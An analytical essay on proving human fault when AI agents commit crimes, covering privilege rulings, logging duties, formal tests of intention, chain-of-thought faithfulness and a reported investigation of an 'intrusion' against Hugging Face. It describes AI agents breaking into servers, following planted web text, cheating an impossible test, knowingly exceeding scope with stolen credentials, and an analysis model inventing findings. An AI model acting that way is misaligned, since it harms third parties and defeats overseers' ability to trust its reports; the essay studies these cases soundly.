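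A request for a picture of a fire doesn't prove that the person lit one, so a prosecutor needs other evidence. An instruction to an AI agent is much closer to the crime. If the shop owner typed "log in to their server with this password", the log would record the act on which an English prosecutor would base the charge. A vague instruction is weaker evidence, and the owner's other conversations might become important. A request for prices "by any means" would look much worse if the owner had asked a chatbot the day before whether a rival could trace a login.

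### Privilege

An owner who discovers the break-in may ask a chatbot whether they have committed a crime. In February 2026, two American courts considered attempts to withhold such conversations from the opposing side.

Bradley Heppner, a company executive charged with fraud, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning he was under investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, and Rakoff (2026) held in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data, so the conversations were not confidential. Heppner's plan to share the material with his lawyers did not make it privileged.

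American law separately protects "work product", meaning material prepared for a lawsuit or trial. Heppner's claim to this protection also failed, because his lawyers had not asked him to use Claude and the documents did not reflect their strategy. Judge Rakoff left open whether the result would have been different if the lawyers had directed him to use it, since Claude might then arguably have acted like an expert assisting a lawyer.

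The other case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, was a civil claim by a woman who represented herself. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti's view that generative AI programs "are tools, not persons". He held that her AI materials were protected work product and that she had not given up the protection by using the software. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) identifies a Colorado civil ruling that also favored protection.

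The results are partly compatible, because Warner was conducting her own case, whereas Heppner had lawyers who had not asked for the work. But the judges disagreed about whether typing something into another company's software counts as sharing it with that company. Rakoff treated it as sharing, while Patti thought such a rule would strip protection from almost anything people draft with modern software. Patti's view is more realistic about how people write, although Bodman's *Client Use of Generative AI During Litigation May Make Privileged Info Discoverable* (2026) cautions that *Warner* does not protect everything.

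Neither ruling would help the shop owner hide the original instruction, because the owner typed it to get prices, before any investigation and without seeking legal advice. Privilege could matter only for what the owner wrote afterwards, and it would then be safer to phone a lawyer.

Courts have also begun to expect people to keep their prompts. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which an expert's team used AI prompts to choose documents for her to review. The court ruled that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, so the other side was entitled to see them, but nobody had kept a complete record. That rule concerns expert evidence and does not oblige an accused person to keep or disclose anything.

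### Privacy, self-incrimination and the temptation not to look

A complete log of the shop's AI agent would contain customers' addresses, employees' messages about their health and, after the break-in, a copy of the stolen price list. Litigation can expose such records even when nobody suspects the users of wrongdoing. Tech Policy Press reports that in November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations in a copyright dispute with the *New York Times* company.

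The operator can reduce the intrusion by storing the text separately, in encrypted form, and putting only its hash into the chain. It can then delete the text without breaking the chain. A court could still use the hash to check a copy that somebody else produced, but nobody could recover the words from the hash alone.

A log can also incriminate the person who keeps it. In the United States, the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects people from being forced to testify against themselves, but the Supreme Court held in *Fisher v. United States* (1976) that it generally does not protect the contents of documents they wrote voluntarily. An owner's instructions to an AI agent are documents of this kind. Companies cannot claim the privilege at all.

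A legal duty to create the log raises a harder problem, because it could force people to incriminate themselves. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a gambler for failing to register for a gambling tax, because registering would have exposed him to prosecution. A duty on all businesses to log their AI agents' activity would probably be constitutional, since most of what they recorded would be lawful. A duty that applied only to people whose agents had already broken into something would be much more like the one in *Marchetti*.

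If companies have no duty to log or monitor what their AI agents do, the law can reward ignorance. A deployer that studies its logs may discover thirty break-ins and be reckless if it carries on. A rival that keeps no logs can truthfully say it didn't know about any break-ins, and it isn't wilfully blind if it suspected nothing. Compulsory logging would remove part of the rival's advantage, but a company can store logs for years without reading them. Article 26 of the AI Act sensibly also requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems, and to suspend their use and alert the authorities if they appear to present certain risks.

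### When the record is missing

Suppose the police find no log on the shop owner's computer. If the law did not require the owner to keep one, its absence is not evidence of guilt. The prosecution must prove what the owner knew, so a gap in the evidence usually helps the defence. Treating the missing log as proof of knowledge would in effect require the owner to prove their innocence.

How the log came to be missing can still be evidence. If an owner who normally kept logs switched them off two minutes before asking for the prices and on again the next morning, a jury could infer that the owner expected something worth hiding. That inference would be unfair if logging was off by default, or if the owner had disabled it months earlier because the disk was full.

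Deleting a log after the break-in is weaker evidence of what the owner knew beforehand, because an innocent owner might do so in a panic on seeing the stolen price list. Destroying the log to obstruct an investigation can be a separate crime, such as perverting the course of justice in England. Prosecutors can charge that crime without treating the deletion as proof that the owner intended the break-in, but they would first have to rule out that the AI agent deleted the log itself.

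English statute sometimes lets a jury draw conclusions from a defendant's silence, for example when the defendant relies in court on a fact they did not mention to the police but reasonably could have. The jury cannot convict on that basis alone, and failing to keep a log is not the same as refusing to answer a question. A legislature could instead create a minor offence of failing to keep required records. It might also require a large deployer to prove that it took reasonable precautions, as Slabe proposes.

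Sometimes the missing record would have helped the accused. For example, the deployer may have deleted the copy of the planted web page under its normal six-month retention policy before the owner was charged. American law offers the owner little help. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), even the police's failure to preserve potentially useful evidence violates the accused's constitutional rights only if they acted in bad faith, and a software company's routine deletion is even less likely to violate those rights. The owner's lawyer should ask the deployer to preserve the log as soon as the break-in is discovered.

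## Reconstructing what an AI agent was trying to do

Suppose the full log of the 3 a.m. break-in survives. It shows that the AI agent read some web pages, entered a leaked password and copied a file, but not why it did so. Although the agent cannot be guilty, a court may still want to know what it was trying to do, because that helps show what the people behind it could have foreseen.

If the owner typed "log in to their server", the agent followed its task when it broke in. If the owner asked only for the prices, and the agent broke in because it could not find them elsewhere, it stretched the task. An owner who knew the prices were not public had some reason to expect trouble. If the agent used the server to mine cryptocurrency, it departed from the task altogether. An agent that Alibaba was training did mine cryptocurrency, but few shop owners would have expected theirs to.

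Courts already infer people's intentions indirectly. Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952), in which the Supreme Court treated criminal intent as a basic requirement that juries ordinarily infer from circumstantial evidence. Jurors can do this for a burglar because they know roughly how people think. That knowledge helps them much less with an AI agent, so a test that does not require them to imagine its state of mind is useful.

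### A test for intended outcomes

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers such a test. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this idea and applies it to AI systems. In this version, an outcome was the reason for a choice if a different action would have been just as good had it been certain to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not water them.

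Both accounts assume that an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how strongly the agent favours the results. Suppose getting next season's prices adds 10 to the utility of the shop's AI agent, the effort of breaking in subtracts 2, and the effort of searching public pages subtracts 1. No public page contains the prices. The break-in also locks out the employee whose password the agent used, but this does not change the agent's utility.

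| Condition | Break in | Search public pages | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual situation | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Break in |
| The agent gets the prices whatever it does | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Search |
| The server does not contain the prices | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Search |
| The employee loses access whatever the agent does | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Break in |

Securing the prices changes the agent's choice, and so does ruling them out, so it intended to get the prices. Securing the lockout changes nothing, so the lockout was a side effect. In symbols, the agent intended outcome *O* if

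*U(a) ≤ U(a′, with O fixed as it is under a)*

where *U* is expected utility, *a* is the action it took and *a′* is the alternative. For the prices, 8 ≤ 9 is true. For the lockout, 8 ≤ −1 is false.

The offence concerns access, which this agent does not value for its own sake, but the test covers means as well as ends. If the server were certain to open and deliver the price list whatever the agent did, searching would again be worth 9 and the agent would not log in, so it intended the access too. Similarly, Ward and colleagues' coffee-fetching robot intends to get the beans, run the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished.

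The simple test fails when an agent has two aims and either alone would be enough to make it act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch because he wants both of them dead. If one death were guaranteed without the bomb, he would still plant it to kill the other person, so the test would wrongly show that he intended neither death. The remedy is to suppose that both deaths are guaranteed together, and to check that guaranteeing any smaller set of outcomes would not have changed his choice.

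The same method works for the shop's agent. If it valued the price list and a customer list at 6 each, breaking in would be worth 12 − 2 = 10. With one list guaranteed, searching would be worth only 5, so the agent would still break in. It would search instead only if both lists were guaranteed, which would make searching worth 11, so it intended to get both.

### How the result depends on the model

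What an agent intends depends on what it believes. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him this way. Similarly, an AI agent that wrongly believed the server belonged to the shop would intend to enter that server without intending to enter a competitor's.

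The result also depends on how the analyst divides up events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss someone who diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. The person intended only the collision if the analyst treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, but intended the death if the analyst combines them. In the shop owner's case, two experts could both apply the definition correctly and still disagree about what the agent intended. The prosecution's expert could treat "unauthorised access" as one event, while the defence's expert could separate the access from the lack of consent and conclude that the agent intended only the access.

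The analyst must also choose which alternative to compare the agent's action with. Suppose the agent could have bought a market report containing the same prices at a cost of 5. If the analyst compares the break-in with doing nothing, the agent broke in to get the prices. But buying the report would also have given it the prices, so compared with that option, it broke in because doing so was cheaper. The second comparison is more useful to a court because it explains why the agent chose an unlawful method over a lawful one.

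Ward and colleagues correct a fault in the earlier definition, which can imply that an agent intends an outcome it cannot influence. Their example is an app that recommends videos and does best when a user falls asleep with it running. The earlier definition implies that the app intends the user to watch only in that case, although it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Their version counts only outcomes the agent believed its action could affect.

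Their definition is still narrower than the law's, because it covers only outcomes that the agent wanted, for their own sake or as a means. Under this definition, a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy a neighbour's car, does not intend to destroy the car. English law could still treat this as oblique intention. An expert who testifies that an AI agent "did not intend" some damage should therefore say which meaning of "intend" they are using.

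### The Operational Agency framework

*Operational Agency* looks for evidence of human fault in the way an AI system works. It uses three proxies:

- The goals that people built into the system are a proxy for intent.
- The system's ability to predict consequences is a proxy for foresight.
- Its safeguards are a proxy for the standard of care.

To reconstruct what an AI agent was trying to do, lawyers would look at design documents, risk warnings the system logged, and the reward function, which is the scoring rule developers use in training.

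The next step is to draw a graph in which each person, company and AI agent is a point and arrows show who influenced whom. Every arrow has a label, such as "control prompt", and a weight (heavy, moderate or light) that reflects its legal significance. In the article's main example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates sub-agents that copy protected material. The developer had rewarded fast data collection, and the system had logged a high probability of infringement before it carried on. The developer's arrow is therefore heavy. The user's arrow is light if the request was innocent, but heavy if the user told the agent to bypass access restrictions.

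In the shop example, the owner's arrow would be light in version A and heavier in version B, where the owner had dismissed an alert. Version C would add a heavy arrow from the stranger who planted the text. If the deployer had ignored thirty reports of break-ins, its arrow would be heavy in every version. The graph is a good checklist because a court using it has to consider everyone who contributed, including people who were not at the keyboard.

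The graph's most obvious weakness is its weights. The article leaves them to the judge or jury and allows any scale. One expert could call a dismissed alert "moderate" and another could call it "heavy", and the graph offers no way to settle the disagreement. A weight also combines kinds of fault that a criminal court has to tell apart. A company's arrow can be heavy because the company wanted the harm or because it was very careless.

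A reward function is also an unreliable guide to what an AI agent learned to pursue. Ward and colleagues describe an experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which researchers wanted an agent to collect a coin and rewarded it for doing so. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end as before.

Using training data as a proxy for foresight could make almost anything foreseeable. The article suggests that a developer who trains a system on data about known risks cannot later claim ignorance of them. A model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of nearly every crime, so on this view its developer could hardly call any crime unforeseeable. A logged warning is more specific, but if nobody read it, it is evidence of negligence at most.

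The framework can also encourage hindsight. One of its case studies concerns a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in October 2023, after another vehicle threw her into its path. The article treats Cruise's later investigation and recall as confirming what the company should have known beforehand. Like the disclosures that followed the Hugging Face intrusion, the investigation and recall are weak evidence of what anybody knew at the time. All five case studies involve claims in tort, civil rights, constitutional or antitrust law, so the article does not test the framework against the demands of a criminal trial.

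### Running the AI agent again

Ward and colleagues' definition can be applied by changing one condition, running the system again and seeing whether it behaves differently. They tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to get the user to seek help.

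Investigators could test the shop's AI agent in the same way, using a copy of the competitor's server. If they gave the agent the prices at the start and it no longer tried to log in, it had probably broken in to get the prices. For version C, they could remove the planted text. If the break-ins stopped, the text was probably the cause. If the break-ins continued at the same rate, the owner's task or the model's training would be a better explanation.

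Another test on GPT-4 produced a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused to translate the same text when the user named the explosive and claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, the test shows that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it behaved differently once the user claimed to have that knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was, or changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. An investigator who tells the shop's agent that "the competitor has already sent us its prices" could similarly make it treat the task as a test. Trying several wordings would reduce this problem.

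Reconstruction is also difficult because an AI agent can behave differently each time it gets the same task. If it breaks in on 1% of runs, investigators need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in, and far more to compare two conditions. That may be practical for a ten-minute task but not for one that takes several days. The developer may also have changed or withdrawn the model by the time of a trial.

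### What chain of thought leaves out

A model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts or answers, is quicker to examine. Even a line that reads like a confession, such as "the prices are not public, so I will try the leaked password", is good evidence of the agent's reasons only if it is "faithful", meaning that it reflects what produced the behaviour.

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a cue to a question. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments in which the cue was a pattern in the example answers or an authority figure's opinion. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

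Newer models that reason at length do better but still leave out a great deal. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When the prompt presented the hint as information from unauthorised access to a system, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%.

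James Chua and Owain Evans got a higher figure for DeepSeek-R1 in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). The model described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. *Lie to Me* points out that this study used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

The gap between 39% and 59% for the same model shows how much the result depends on the test. Both studies also used models that are old by late-2026 standards, and answering a multiple-choice question is very different from working overnight with a set of passwords. An expert witness should measure the faithfulness of the shop's agent on similar tasks rather than quote either figure as its error rate.

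*Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness from "monitorability", because a model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits an important factor. In version C, the agent might truthfully write that the owner needs the prices but leave out that a web page had told it to use the password.

Investigators can also interfere with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several established methods, such as asking for an answer without any reasoning, inserting a mistake, or replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the written reasoning may have had little influence on it. For the shop's agent, investigators could cut off the chain of thought before it mentions the password and see whether the agent still logs in.

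*Position* (2026) describes a check that fits legal questions better. The investigator changes the factor that the agent called decisive in its chain of thought. If the agent wrote that it was logging in because the prices were not public, the investigator publishes them on a test website and runs the agent again. If the agent still logs in, its stated reason was false or incomplete. This is close to Ward and colleagues' test, with the chain of thought used to choose which condition to change.

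What a chain of thought omits is much weaker evidence than what it contains. Suppose a juror in version C thinks it 50% likely that the planted text steered the agent, and then learns that the agent never mentioned the text in its chain of thought. Assume that agents like this mention a real influence a quarter of the time and never mention one that had no effect. The omission should lower the juror's estimate only from 50% to 43%. By contrast, a written plan that the agent then carries out step by step is strong evidence of what it was trying to do, because its actions corroborate the plan.

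### Reading a model's internal states

A model's internal calculations might reveal what its chain of thought leaves out. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) present VERITAS, a method that describes in words how a model's computation develops from layer to layer as the model writes its chain of thought. They trained a classifier on features of these descriptions to detect how and where the reasoning becomes unfaithful, and found that the method can work across datasets and model designs.

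A court could use VERITAS to identify parts of a chain of thought it should not trust, but detecting unfaithful reasoning is different from detecting a plan to break in. An expert would also need access to the model's internals, which companies often keep secret. A US federal judge applying *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) would consider whether anyone had tested the method and how often it was wrong. Good results on standard datasets would not settle either question for an AI agent with passwords and a web browser.

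### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026), which examines the Hugging Face intrusion, is the fullest attempt so far to reconstruct AI agents' aims. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

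Software classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around the busiest hour, to find out why they joined. Of these, 97 showed an interest in how the security test was scored and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Another 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Most had more than one reason. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scoring, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or earlier records.

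Many agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, so they looked for a way to cheat. They also believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts to check that they had followed the rules. METR understands that OpenAI was not running such a check, so much of their effort served no purpose. To explain their behaviour, an analyst has to consider what the agents believed as well as how the test really worked. This is why Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of the agent's own beliefs about the world.

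The investigators found strong evidence that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for such reasoning, so the check does not show exactly how common it was. A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A search of all the transcripts found no more than six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

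These findings help both sides in a case against OpenAI. The instructions limited the agents to a specified weakness in the target software, which is evidence that the company did not want them to attack anyone else. But the agents were still pursuing a passing score, and it is easier to foresee that persistent software will cheat when given an impossible task than that it will attack for no apparent reason. The agents' recognition that they were out of scope is not evidence that OpenAI's staff knew this, unless somebody was reading the agents' reasoning at the time.

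The investigation's scope was narrow. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed to answer seven questions. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It took no payment, although it used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

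After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. The investigators therefore could not rerun it under altered conditions and had to infer the agents' motives mostly from what the agents had written and done.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. The model missed a large amount of data in a draft chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR could not rule out that it had been deliberately misleading. The investigators also had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were falsified in places.

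### Proof beyond reasonable doubt

A prosecutor does not have to prove every piece of evidence beyond reasonable doubt, only the elements of the offence. Whether a reconstruction is good enough therefore depends on what the prosecutor wants to prove with it. METR's reconstruction is convincing evidence that many agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. It would be weak evidence about one particular agent, because so much of it relies on unreliable software. For that, a human expert should read the agent's whole transcript and compare it with Hugging Face's server records. This would be much easier in the shop owner's case, which involves one AI agent and one night.

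Even a perfect reconstruction of the agent's aim would not prove what the owner intended or knew. Hundreds of reruns might establish that the shop's agent broke in because it could not find the prices on any public page, but they would not establish that the owner knew the prices were not public.

If the owner read the agent's plan and clicked "continue", it hardly matters whether the chain of thought was faithful. The prosecutor would be using it to show that the owner was warned, and the owner could have learned from it what the agent was about to do even if it misstated the agent's reasons.

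The defence needs only to raise a reasonable doubt, so imperfect evidence can be useful to it. Suppose the AI agent breaks in on 40 of 100 reruns with the stranger's planted text, and on none of 100 reruns without it. The owner's lawyer could argue that the text may well have caused the original break-in, and the prosecutor would find it hard to rule that out.

The same result could help convict the stranger on the American charge, which requires proof that the stranger caused the access. The agent didn't break in during any of the 100 runs without the text, so the true rate without it is probably below 3%. If the log also shows that the agent read the text just before using the password in it, a jury could be sure that the text caused the break-in.
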